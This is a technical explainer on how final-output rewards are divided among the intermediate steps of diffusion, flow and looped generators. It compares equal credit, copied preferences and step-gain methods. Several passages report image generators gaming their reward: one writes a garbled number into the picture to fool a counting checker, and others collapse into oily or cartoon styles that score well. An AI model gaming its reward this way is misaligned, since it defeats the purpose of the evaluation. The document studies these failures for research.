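# How judgments of a final output are assigned to the intermediate steps of diffusion and other iterative generators

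## Generators that revise a whole output, and the single judgment at the end

Diffusion models turn random noise into a finished image, video or text over a series of steps. Each step takes the whole current draft and returns a cleaner version. Several other generators now work similarly, including language models that fill in blanks out of order and models that run the same layers over a hidden vector several times before producing a word. People who want to improve such a system usually judge only the finished output, by rating an image, picking the better of two, or checking whether an answer is right. Training has to turn this final judgment into a signal for every step that produced the output. The share of the judgment assigned to a step is called its credit.

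Dividing credit among steps is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. Iterative generators make it harder because a person often cannot judge the steps by looking at them. A chess player can look back at move twelve and form an opinion of it, but an early state of an image generator looks like static, and the state of a looped language model is a vector of about two thousand numbers for each word or word fragment.

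### What each step revises

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, from left to right, and do not go back. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight text diffusion model, explains that an autoregressive model splits the probability of a text into one factor per position, while a diffusion model splits it over levels of noise. Dieleman's *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) points out that left-to-right writing is only one way to build a sequence iteratively. Calling the alternatives "non-sequential" can mislead, because their steps still happen in order and each depends on the one before. They differ from autoregressive models in that each step acts on the whole output or hidden state instead of only adding the next token.

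Image diffusion is the oldest and best-studied case. During training, noise gradually corrupts real images and a network learns to undo the damage. Generation then starts from pure noise, $x_T$, and runs through a series of intermediate states down to the finished image, $x_0$. The whole series is a trajectory. At each step the network predicts a mean for the next state and the sampler adds a little fresh noise around it:

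$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

where $c$ is the prompt and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Flow models, a close relative, learn from straight-line mixtures of image and noise, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, with $t$ now running between 0 and 1 and $x_1$ standing for the noise. The network learns the direction from image to noise, and generation follows that direction backwards.

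These steps do different jobs. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, explain why the layout of a picture appears before its details. Natural images hold most of their energy in low spatial frequencies, meaning broad shapes and areas of colour, whereas noise is equally strong at all frequencies. For a frequency $k$ the ratio of signal to noise at time $t$ is therefore

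$$\mathrm{SNR}_t(k) = \left(\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^2 \frac{1}{|k|^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

Near $t = 1$, only broad shapes stand out from the noise. As $t$ falls, the first factor grows and finer details become visible. For example, an early step may determine where a dog stands, while a late step may determine the texture of its fur.

Masked diffusion language models apply the idea to text, with blanks as the noise. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained iLLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter model of this kind, by drawing a random masking ratio for each training text, blanking out each token with that probability, and having the model predict the missing tokens from the visible ones on either side. To generate text, the model appends a block of blanks to the prompt, predicts all of them at once, keeps its most confident predictions and leaves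 the others blank for another round. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) notes that the kept tokens become context for later rounds. A token kept early on weak evidence can therefore affect all the predictions that follow.

*From Interface to Inference* (2026) describes open versions of such models with 7 to 100 billion parameters, as well as commercial ones. The base version of iLLaDA averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks, against 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model of similar size. The version tuned to follow instructions averaged 67.1 against its counterpart's 77.1. Nie and colleagues attribute most of that gap to reinforcement learning, which only Qwen2.5 had received.

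DiffusionGemma did go through a reinforcement-learning stage, and it also relaxes the rule that a committed token cannot change. It starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens instead of blanks and revises them in parallel, in up to 48 steps and about 12 on average. Later steps can overwrite any token in the canvas. Once a canvas is finished, the model freezes it and starts the next, so the text still grows from left to right in blocks. The reinforcement-learning stage raised the model's average on two hard science and coding benchmarks by ten points. It also trained the model to need fewer steps, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from rewards alone.

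Text generators may not keep using discrete tokens either. In *Towards Training Your Language Flow Model from Scratch*, Rombach (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter flow model on roughly a trillion tokens and found it competitive with open discrete diffusion models in mathematics, code and instruction following. If this work continues, rules devised for assigning credit to steps in image flows might transfer to text fairly directly.

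Looped language models still generate text from left to right, but they repeat computation for each token. Zhu, Wang and colleagues built the Ouro models (*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, 2025), which send their hidden state through the same stack of layers up to four times before choosing a token. The Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. But more passes do not always mean more deliberation. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues examined eight looped models (*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, 2026) and found that in six of them, between 76 and 89 percent of generated tokens had already reached their final form after the first pass.

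A model that uses continuous thoughts takes the hidden vector from the end of one pass and feeds it back as an extra input, where a written reasoning step would go. Looping instead runs the layers again at the same position. *LoopMTP* (2026) treats both as forms of latent reasoning, in which a model can work through a problem in hidden vectors without putting its intermediate steps into words. Continuous thoughts fit the label "non-sequential" only loosely, since they follow one another much as words do. Some hybrids fit it better. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes one, LaDiR, which compresses a reasoning trace into blocks of latent thoughts and refines each block by diffusion.

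### Denoising as a series of decisions

To apply reinforcement learning to an image generator, someone has to say what counts as a decision. Two papers from May 2023 gave nearly the same answer independently: Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, whose method goes by the name DDPO, and Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*. Both treat denoising as a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of an agent that observes a state, acts, and lands in a new state. In the notation of Black and colleagues:

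- the state is $(c, t, x_t)$, the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image;
- the action is $x_{t-1}$, the next, slightly cleaner image;
- the policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the denoising distribution $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$ itself;
- the reward is $r(x_0, c)$ once the image is finished, and zero at every step before that.

The image the sampler draws at each step becomes the next state. Nothing outside the model intervenes between steps, so the only external feedback comes at the end.

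This framing helps because it uses the probability of each step, which is an ordinary Gaussian and can be computed exactly. The probability that a diffusion model assigns to a finished image is intractable because it sums over every trajectory that could have led to that image. An earlier approach, reward-weighted regression, treated the whole generation as a single action and retrained the model on its own samples, giving more weight to those that scored well. This required approximating the intractable probability. Black and colleagues compared the two approaches on three rewards (small file size, large file size and predicted beauty). On all three, the step-by-step version reached higher scores for the same number of reward evaluations.

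Both papers build on a method by Ying Fan and Kangwook Lee from earlier in 2023, which rewarded a diffusion model for fooling a network trained to tell real images from generated ones. Black and colleagues trace the idea of generation as a chain of decisions to a 2015 paper by Philip Bachman and Doina Precup. Later accounts such as *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) nonetheless date that idea to the two papers, and most later work on images starts from their formulas.

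DPOK adds a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Fan and colleagues could not compute the difference between the original and new models' distributions of finished images, so they penalised an upper bound on it, the sum of the differences at each step. The penalty therefore varies from step to step, while the reward does not. The penalty measures how far a step has moved from what the original model would do, rather than how good the step was.

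### Turning human comparisons into a score

A training run needs far more judgments than people can supply, so most image work uses a reward model in their place. Fan and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which developers ask annotators to compare generated images and then fine-tune a model that already links pictures with text so that its scores agree with the annotators' choices.

The usual bridge from choices to numbers is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden score and assumes that the chance of a person preferring image $A$ to image $B$ depends only on the difference between the scores:

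$$P(A \succ B \mid c) = \frac{e^{r(A,c)}}{e^{r(A,c)} + e^{r(B,c)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A,c) - r(B,c))}}$$

Two images with equal scores have the same predicted chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an image's chance to about 73 percent, and a two-point lead to about 88 percent. Training minimises $-\log P(\text{winner} \succ \text{loser})$ over all the recorded pairs, which makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the reward model. Adding ten to the score of every image for a given prompt changes none of the predicted choices, so strictly speaking a score has meaning only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

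Some reward models learn from ratings instead. The aesthetic predictor that Black and colleagues used is a linear model fitted to 176,000 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. Whatever the source of the training data, annotators judged finished images, so the reward models weren't trained on judgments of half-denoised ones.

Training can also exploit flaws in stand-ins. In one experiment, Black and colleagues asked for a given number of animals and used a vision-language model, which describes pictures in words, to check the result. The generator learned to get high scores by writing something like the requested number in the picture, even when it drew the wrong number of animals. One image had the text "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

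### From one score to a training signal

With the decision process in place, the basic rule for learning from the final judgment is the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the weights so as to raise the expected reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x_0, c)\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_T)\,\big], \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c),$$

where $g_t$ is the change in the weights that makes step $t$ more likely.

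The generator produces a batch of trajectories, the reward model scores each finished image, and the update makes every step of a trajectory more likely in proportion to that score. Since each step is a Gaussian, the update does this by moving the network's predicted mean towards the state that the sampler drew. Black and colleagues used 50 denoising steps, so each image's score scales 50 of these adjustments.

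This is correct on average. If the random draw at step 30 has no influence on the score, high and low scores are equally likely to follow draws in any direction, so the adjustments cancel over enough trajectories. In a batch of a few hundred, they cancel only partly, and the remainder is noise. Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, a study of removing unwanted concepts from image models, attribute erratic updates and weak credit assignment to rewards that arrive only at the end.

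Subtracting a baseline removes part of the noise. If all scores are positive, the raw formula reinforces even the worst image in the batch, though less than the best. Comparing each score with a typical score for the same prompt gives an advantage, which is negative when the score is lower than typical. Black and colleagues kept a running mean and standard deviation of the scores for each prompt. Another option is to train a second network to estimate the value of a state, which is the final judgment to expect if the current generator continues from that state.

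Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came out of work on mathematical reasoning in language models in 2024, does without the second network. It generates a group of $N$ outputs for the same prompt and measures each against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}$$

Four images with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.22, so their advantages are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The calculation suits Bradley-Terry reward models because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the advantages. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) traces a line of methods from DDPO and DPOK through GRPO to Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, which brought group-relative advantages to image generators in 2025. The formula ranks whole outputs, because the index $i$ runs over images and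 no term refers to a step.

### Preferences and answer checks

Experiments on text and latent reasoning mostly judge the final output automatically, with a program that compares the model's answer with a known solution or runs its code against tests. *LoopRPT* (2026), for instance, trains a looped language model by rewarding outputs that match the true continuation of a text. Image experiments more often use a learned preference score. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs the DDPO procedure with two of these, HPSv2 and PickScore. This division has exceptions, since file size is an automatic check on an image and the rewards for DiffusionGemma covered helpfulness as well as mathematics and code.

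The difference affects the information available to a credit rule. A preference score is graded, so it can show that one image is slightly better than another, but it inherits the reward model's blind spots. An answer check is harder to fool with a wrong answer, but it usually returns only right or wrong. If one of eight attempts is right, the formula above gives it an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the group. An answer check will also pass a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. A rule that improves images under a preference score may therefore fail on mathematics under an answer check, and vice versa, so success in one setting is weak evidence about the other.

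Two questions remain open under either kind of judgment. The first is how to divide the final judgment among the steps: evenly, by each step's estimated contribution, or by its position in the process. The second is whether a given division rewards good steps specifically or any steps that preceded a good result. Savani and colleagues describe a trajectory that gives an object the wrong colour early on and corrects it later. If the finished image scores well and every step shares equally in the score, training reinforces both the error and the correction. A generator trained this way could still produce better and better images, so rising scores on finished outputs aren't enough to show that the division rewards good steps.

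## Giving every step the same credit as the final output

The simplest rule for assigning a final judgment copies it to every step. If $A_i$ is the advantage of image $i$ over the other images in its group, equal credit sets the credit of each step in its trajectory to

$$\hat{A}^{\,i}_t = A_i \qquad \text{for every } t = 1, \dots, T.$$

Suppose a generator makes four images for one prompt, in ten steps each, and the reward model scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Each score is 0.1 higher than in the earlier example, so the advantages are still about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Every step behind the best image receives 1.34, whether it settled the composition or only smoothed a patch of sky, and every step behind the worst image receives −1.34.

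Giving every step the same credit as the final output is the usual starting point for reinforcement learning on image generators. In *DanceGRPO*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) say they apply the same reward at all steps because rewards are sparse in practice. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) calls the resulting credit-assignment problem severe, but the baseline in *AdaGRPO* (2026) still computes one advantage per image and uses it at every step.

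### Making a deterministic flow random

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, apply this rule to flow models. Their method maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho^i_t A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho^i_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right], \qquad \rho^i_t = \frac{p_\theta(x^i_{t-1}\mid x^i_t, c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x^i_{t-1}\mid x^i_t, c)}.$$

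Only $A_i$ is computed from the judgment of the final image. The ratio $\rho$ is the probability of a given step under the updated network divided by its probability under the network that produced the images. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1 in a single round. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ penalises drift from the original model, much as in DPOK.

A flow model in ordinary use has no such ratio. Its sampler follows a differential equation, $dx_t = v_\theta(x_t, t)\,dt$, where $v_\theta$ is the direction the network has learned. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) points out that all the randomness comes from the initial noise. The sampler never makes two different moves from the same state, so training has no alternative moves to compare there. Finding the probability of a move also takes a lot of computation, because it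 requires an estimate of how the flow stretches and compresses the space around each state.

Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at each step. Noise alone would spread the states out and spoil the images, so they also add a pull towards more probable states. They find its strength with the Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how a probability distribution changes under drift and noise. The result leaves the distribution of states at every noise level as it was:

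$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v_\theta\big)\right]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Generation runs from $t=1$ down to $t=0$, so $\Delta t$ is negative. The expression $x_t + (1-t)v_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise it started from. Each step therefore removes slightly more of the old noise than a deterministic step would and adds new noise in its place. The new noise makes each step a Gaussian whose probability the trainer can compute exactly. With 40 steps, the images from the random and deterministic samplers looked the same.

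Liu and colleagues set the noise level to $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ and got the best results with $a = 0.7$. At $a = 0.1$ the model explored too little and improved slowly, while very large values ruined the images and the reward fell to zero. They also trained on 10-step trajectories and kept 40 steps for normal use, which made training more than four times faster. The 10-step images had blurred details and drifting colours, but the method depends only on which images in a group are better.

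Equal credit worked well in these experiments. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 63 to 95 percent on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check counts, colours and positions. The model's accuracy at rendering requested text rose from 59 to 92 percent. Some of the improvement carried over to harder prompts. After training on two to four objects, the model drew five or six correctly 48 percent of the time, up from 13 percent.

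Xue and colleagues made a similar conversion in the same month and extended it to video. Their training raised the motion-quality score of HunyuanVideo, an open video generator, from 1.37 to 3.85. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) later trained flow models without converting them, so reinforcement learning on flow models is possible without the added noise that this family of methods requires.

### Why equal credit is correct on average

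Equal credit can give individual steps too much or too little credit, but these errors average out under the policy gradient. As before, let $g_t = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$ be the change in the weights that makes step $t$ more likely. Equal credit multiplies each $g_t$ by the final score $r$. The proof that this gives the right update on average has two parts.

First, average over everything that can happen after step $t$. Once $x_{t-1}$ exists, the rest of the trajectory depends only on that state and the prompt, so the average final score is the value of the state, $V(x_{t-1})$:

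$$\mathbb{E}[\,r\,g_t\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,V(x_{t-1})\,g_t\,].$$

Second, probabilities always sum to one, so making some moves from $x_t$ more likely makes others less likely, and $g_t$ averages to zero over the moves available:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,g_t \mid x_t\,] = \int p_\theta \,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta \; dx_{t-1} = \nabla_\theta \int p_\theta \; dx_{t-1} = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Any quantity that was already settled at $x_t$ can therefore come off the score without changing the average. Subtracting $V(x_t)$ gives

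$$\mathbb{E}[\,r\,g_t\,] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\big(V(x_{t-1}) - V(x_t)\big)\,g_t\,\big].$$

On the right-hand side, the step's credit is its own step gain, which the methods in the next section are designed to estimate directly. Equal credit produces the same update over enough trajectories.

This partly answers the worry about the object that starts in the wrong colour and ends in the right one. Equal credit reinforces the early error in that trajectory, but in other trajectories the generator makes the same error and never corrects it, and their low scores discourage it. If the generator nearly always corrects the error, the average credit for the error is close to zero, and training barely changes how often it occurs.

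The cost is noise. The final score is the value of the starting state plus all the step gains:

$$r = V(x_T) + \sum_{s=1}^{T}\big(V(x_{s-1}) - V(x_s)\big).$$

Equal credit gives every step the sum of all the steps' gains, although each step contributed only one of them. The gains are uncorrelated, so if ten steps contribute equally to the variance in scores from a given start, 90 percent of the variance in each step's credit comes from the other nine. With 50 steps, the share is 98 percent. Training can still succeed, but it needs more images to find the same update direction.

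Two choices by Xue and colleagues fit this reasoning. They start all the images for a prompt from the same noise, which removes differences in $V(x_T)$ from the comparison, though their stated reason was that different starting noise led to unstable training and reward hacking in video. They also skip a random 40 percent of the steps in each update and report no loss of performance, as expected if updates from a random sample of steps point, on average, in the same direction as updates from all of them. Training on only the first 30 percent of steps produced a disproportionate share of the improvement but performed worse in the end than training on all of them, so the steps evidently differ in importance even though they receive the same credit.

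The proof applies exactly to the plain policy gradient. Practical methods differ from it in small ways, none of which comes from giving every step the same credit. Including an image in its own group average multiplies the expected update by $1 - 1/N$, a reduction of about 4 percent for the groups of 24 in Flow-GRPO, but doesn't change its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts whose images get similar scores, and clipping removes some updates. The proof also applies to the sampler used in training, which in Flow-GRPO takes 10 random steps, while the sampler that users get takes 40 deterministic steps.

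### Copying a preference onto intermediate states

Another family of methods skips the reward model and learns directly from pairs of outputs. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, compares the trained model with a frozen reference copy. For a preferred output $x^w$ and a rejected output $x^l$, it minimises

$$-\log S\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}\right), \qquad S(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

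This is the Bradley-Terry formula with each score replaced by the logarithm of how much more likely the model has made the output. The usual difficulty with diffusion models is that nobody can compute the probability of a finished image.

Diffusion-DPO starts from a loss over whole trajectories. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains how it then uses Jensen's inequality to replace that loss with an upper bound made of single steps. In practice, the trainer adds noise to both finished images and checks how well the model can predict the noise. Let $d^w$ be the trained model's squared prediction error on the noisy copy of the preferred image minus the reference model's error, and let $d^l$ be the same difference for the rejected image. In the form that *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses,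 the loss at a randomly chosen step is

$$-\log S\big(-\beta\, T\, \omega_t\, (d^w - d^l)\big),$$

where $\omega_t$ is a weight for the noise level. The loss falls when the model gets better at restoring the preferred image and worse at restoring the rejected one. The same label applies at every noise level.

D3PO, introduced by Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, applies the DPO formula to each denoising step, with $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$ in place of the probability of the image. The main difference from Diffusion-DPO, according to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), is that D3PO uses states from the model's own denoising process, while Diffusion-DPO makes them by adding noise to finished images.

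Yang and colleagues worked step by step because applying DPO to a whole trajectory means storing gradients for 20 to 50 intermediate images, which would take more than 100 gigabytes of memory. In D3PO, they explicitly assume that if people prefer one final image, every step in its trajectory is better than the corresponding step in the other image's trajectory. They compare this to game-playing systems that give every move in a won game +1 and every move in a lost game −1.

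D3PO learned from human feedback despite any error in assuming that every step deserves the same credit as the final image. Evaluators compared pairs of images for 4,000 prompts in each of ten rounds of training. In a later test of how well images matched the prompt, people preferred D3PO's images 55.7 percent of the time, against 18.7 percent for reward-weighted training and 14.7 percent for the original model.

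The comparison with games helps to show where preference copying resembles equal credit and where it goes further. At D3PO's first update the trained model and the reference are identical, and the gradient of its loss is

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x^w_{t-1} \mid x^w_t, c) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x^l_{t-1} \mid x^l_t, c)\Big).$$

That is equal credit with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, so the proof above applies. But as the model moves away from the reference, the factor of one half becomes a weight that depends on how strongly the model already favours each of the two steps. If a good step belongs to a trajectory that lost for other reasons, then the more the model has come to favour that step, the more strongly the loss lowers its probability. The loss treats the copied label as correct for each step, so errors in the label no longer simply average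 out.

In its experiments with human feedback, D3PO replaces the reference with the latest model after every round, which should keep training closer to the harmless case. Diffusion-DPO lacks this protection because the current generator did not produce the noisy states it trains on. Its justification is instead that lowering its upper bound limits the trajectory loss, but the bound may be loose.

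### Evidence on intermediate preference orders

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, object to copying the final image's label to every intermediate step. They argue that a noisy image's quality is the average score of all the finished images it could lead to, and that a single finished image is only one sample from them. Suppose state A leads to images that average 6.5 and state B to images that average 6.0, both with a standard deviation of one point. B's image will score higher about 36 percent of the time, and the copied label will then wrongly mark B as the better state.

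Ren and colleagues looked for such reversals by scoring the predicted final output at intermediate steps. They present pairs of images that are ranked one way at an intermediate step and the opposite way when finished, both for a predictor of beauty and for ImageReward, a model of human preferences. These examples show that reversals happen, but not how common they are.

The scores behind these comparisons are estimates. Ren and colleagues checked them by completing each of 100 intermediate states 100 times. The average error in the beauty estimate was 5.5 percent with 12 of 20 steps left and 0.5 percent at the last step. For file size, the error with 12 steps left was 23 percent. They consider the estimates accurate enough because training depends only on which of two states scores higher. But 5.5 percent of a typical beauty score is about 0.3 points, nearly half the improvement that D3PO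 achieved. Early rankings may often be wrong unless the two states have similar errors that cancel out.

Their own method, TailorPO, generates two candidates from the same intermediate state, ranks them, trains on the pair and continues from the better one. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 45 prompts about animals. They also ran a separate experiment to distinguish the effect of better labels from that of a shared starting state. The last two rows below come from that experiment, which used one random seed, while the other rows average three runs.

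| Training method | Beauty score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.79 | 0.65 |
| DDPO (equal credit) | 6.57 | 0.99 |
| D3PO (copied preferences) | 6.46 | 0.95 |
| Ranking intermediate states only | 6.40 | 0.98 |
| Ranking plus a shared starting state | 6.69 | 1.16 |

Replacing copied labels with step-by-step rankings made almost no difference by itself. Results clearly improved when both candidates also started from the same state. This weakens the case that wrong labels are D3PO's main limitation, at least in this setting.

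Ren and colleagues argue that a shared state helps because different starting states can turn D3PO's gradient towards the rejected image. The algebra does not quite support this, because the term they blame, the difference between the two predicted means, cancels an opposite term in the difference between the two sampled states. For steps drawn from the current model, only the fresh noise in each step remains. A simpler explanation is that two candidates from the same state share the random outcomes of all earlier steps, so the comparison is less noisy.

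Other comparisons favour policy gradients over copied preferences. Xue and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to increase its HPS-v2.1 preference score, which rose from 0.239 to 0.365 with DanceGRPO, to 0.297 with DDPO and only to 0.241 with DPO. Liu and colleagues found that Flow-GRPO beat a version of DPO that trained on the best and worst image in each group. These tests do not isolate the effect of copying preferences, because DPO also ignores how much better one image is than the other, and Liu's version ignores every image between the best and worst.

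### When the final judgment rewards surface appearance

Giving every step equal credit is correct on average, but only with respect to the score being used. If glossy pictures score higher, the average update reinforces the steps that make pictures glossy, and dividing credit more precisely would make the generator produce glossy pictures sooner.

Flow-GRPO shows that training on a narrow score can harm qualities the score leaves out. Its GenEval reward measures objects, colours and positions, not picture quality. Without the penalty for drift, the model reached 95 percent accuracy, but an independent measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, accuracy was the same and quality fell only to 4.01, although training took longer. When Liu and colleagues trained on the preference score PickScore, removing the penalty did not reduce quality, but the pictures converged on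 one style and different starting noise gave nearly identical results.

Xue and colleagues left out this penalty and saw a related problem, with models trained only on HPS-v2.1 tending to produce unnatural, "oily" images. For FLUX, an open flow model, this training raised the preference score from 0.304 to 0.372 but lowered GenEval from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding advantages from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches its text, raised the preference score less, to 0.343, but lifted GenEval to 0.687. Training on HPS-v2.1 alone did, however, improve the GenEval score of the weaker Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 0.421 to 0.521.

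In *Towards Better Alignment* (CVPR 2025), Hu, Zhang and colleagues used DDPO to make Stable Diffusion follow prompts such as "a bear washing dishes", but the model ended up drawing only cartoons. They suggest that such scenes mostly appear as cartoons in the original training data, so cartoons get higher scores for matching the prompt. They blame sparse reward, which makes it hard to tell whether the style or the content earned the score.

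Hu and colleagues' remedy, B²-DiffuRL, first trains only the last steps and gradually extends training back to the earlier ones. At the start of each training interval, it generates several images from the same intermediate state, and it learns from the best and worst if the best scores above average and the worst below. These images usually share a style, so style is unlikely to explain the difference in their scores. Hu and colleagues report that B²-DiffuRL matches prompts better and produces more diverse images than DDPO, without extra computation.

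But sparse reward is probably only part of the cause. If cartoons score higher, the early steps that lead to them have positive step gains, so exact credit assignment would also reinforce those steps. Branching seems to help partly because it keeps the style preference out of the comparison, which changes both what training rewards and how precisely it assigns credit.

The most detailed measurements come from Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They call it "preference mode collapse" when a generator converges on a narrow range of high-scoring images. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, measures whether images vary as requested. Its 3,200 prompts are divided equally among requests for different people, artistic styles, layouts, and lighting or colour. The table gives their results for FLUX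 after training on HPS-v2.1 alone. Lower is better for faces, and higher is better in every other column.

| Model | HPS-v2.1 | GenEval | Faces | Styles | Layouts | Lighting and colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, original | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
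| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest preference score but the lowest diversity on all four measures, and its coverage of artistic styles fell by three quarters. Adding CLIP to the reward helped both methods, but DanceGRPO's GenEval score recovered only to 0.581. Xue and colleagues had found that the same combination raised FLUX above its starting point, so how well this works appears to depend on the details of training.

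D²-Align, Chen and colleagues' own method, corrects the reward model. They noticed that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowered the score of an overly glossy picture, which suggested that changing the text side of the reward model could offset its bias. Instead of choosing words by hand, they keep the generator fixed and learn a vector $b$ that shifts the reward model's numerical representation of the prompt, $e$. With $e_+$ and $e_-$ as the rescaled versions of $e + b$ and $e - b$, the corrected reward compares the image with

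$$\tilde{e} = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-), \qquad \omega = 1.5.$$

They then freeze $b$ and train the generator on the corrected reward. This lowered the preference score somewhat but kept diversity at or above the original level, and people preferred its images to those of the other methods. D²-Align also differs from the GRPO methods by following the reward model's gradient directly, so the table alone isn't enough to tell how much the correction contributed. But Chen and colleagues found that adding the learned vector to other training methods reduced the collapse, which suggests that the reward model's bias is a substantial cause.

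## Crediting a step by how much it improves the expected result

Giving every step equal credit moves training in the right direction on average, but it mixes each step's effect with the effects of all the others. Several methods instead estimate how much each step changed the expected result and use that change as the step's credit. This requires scores for intermediate states, which reward models for finished images do not directly provide. The methods differ mainly in how they get these scores.

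### Values and step gains

The value of a state, which already appeared in the analysis of equal credit, is an average over everything the current generator might do next. Leaving out the prompt to keep the notation short,

$$V(x_t) = \mathbb{E}[\,r(x_0) \mid x_t\,].$$

The step gains, and their sum over a trajectory, are then

$$\Delta_t = V(x_{t-1}) - V(x_t), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t = r(x_0) - V(x_T).$$

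The steps' credits add up to the total improvement because every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. This leaves the value of the finished image, which is its score, minus the value at the start.

If the starting noise in a three-step trajectory has a value of 0.50 and the later states have values of 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90, the step gains are −0.20, +0.40 and +0.20, which add up to 0.40. If all the images in a group start from the same noise, their average score should be close to 0.50, so equal credit would give each step about +0.40 before rescaling. Training with step gains instead discourages the first step and gives the second twice as much credit as the third.

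A negative gain means that the sampler drew a worse move than average from that state, not necessarily that the resulting state looks bad. Exact gains average zero at every state because the average value of the possible next states, weighted by their probability, is $V(x_t)$. After the move with a gain of −0.20, the current generator averages a score of 0.30, so this trajectory was lucky to reach 0.90. If training later makes the generator better at recovering from such states, the same early move will lower the expected score by less.

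### Scoring a predicted final output

The cheapest way to estimate a value is to predict the finished image from the intermediate state and score the prediction. In a flow model the network has already done most of the work. Because it learned by minimising squared error, the direction $v_\theta$ is its estimate of the average of $x_1 - x_0$ over all the images and noise that could have produced $x_t$. Following that direction all the way back gives an average image:

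$$\hat{x}_0(t) = x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t, t) \approx \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t].$$

This is a version of Tweedie's formula, which recovers the average clean signal behind a noisy observation. It needs no further run of the network. But an average of many possible images is usually blurry, especially early in generation, and *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that early predictions look unlike the images that ordinary scorers can handle.

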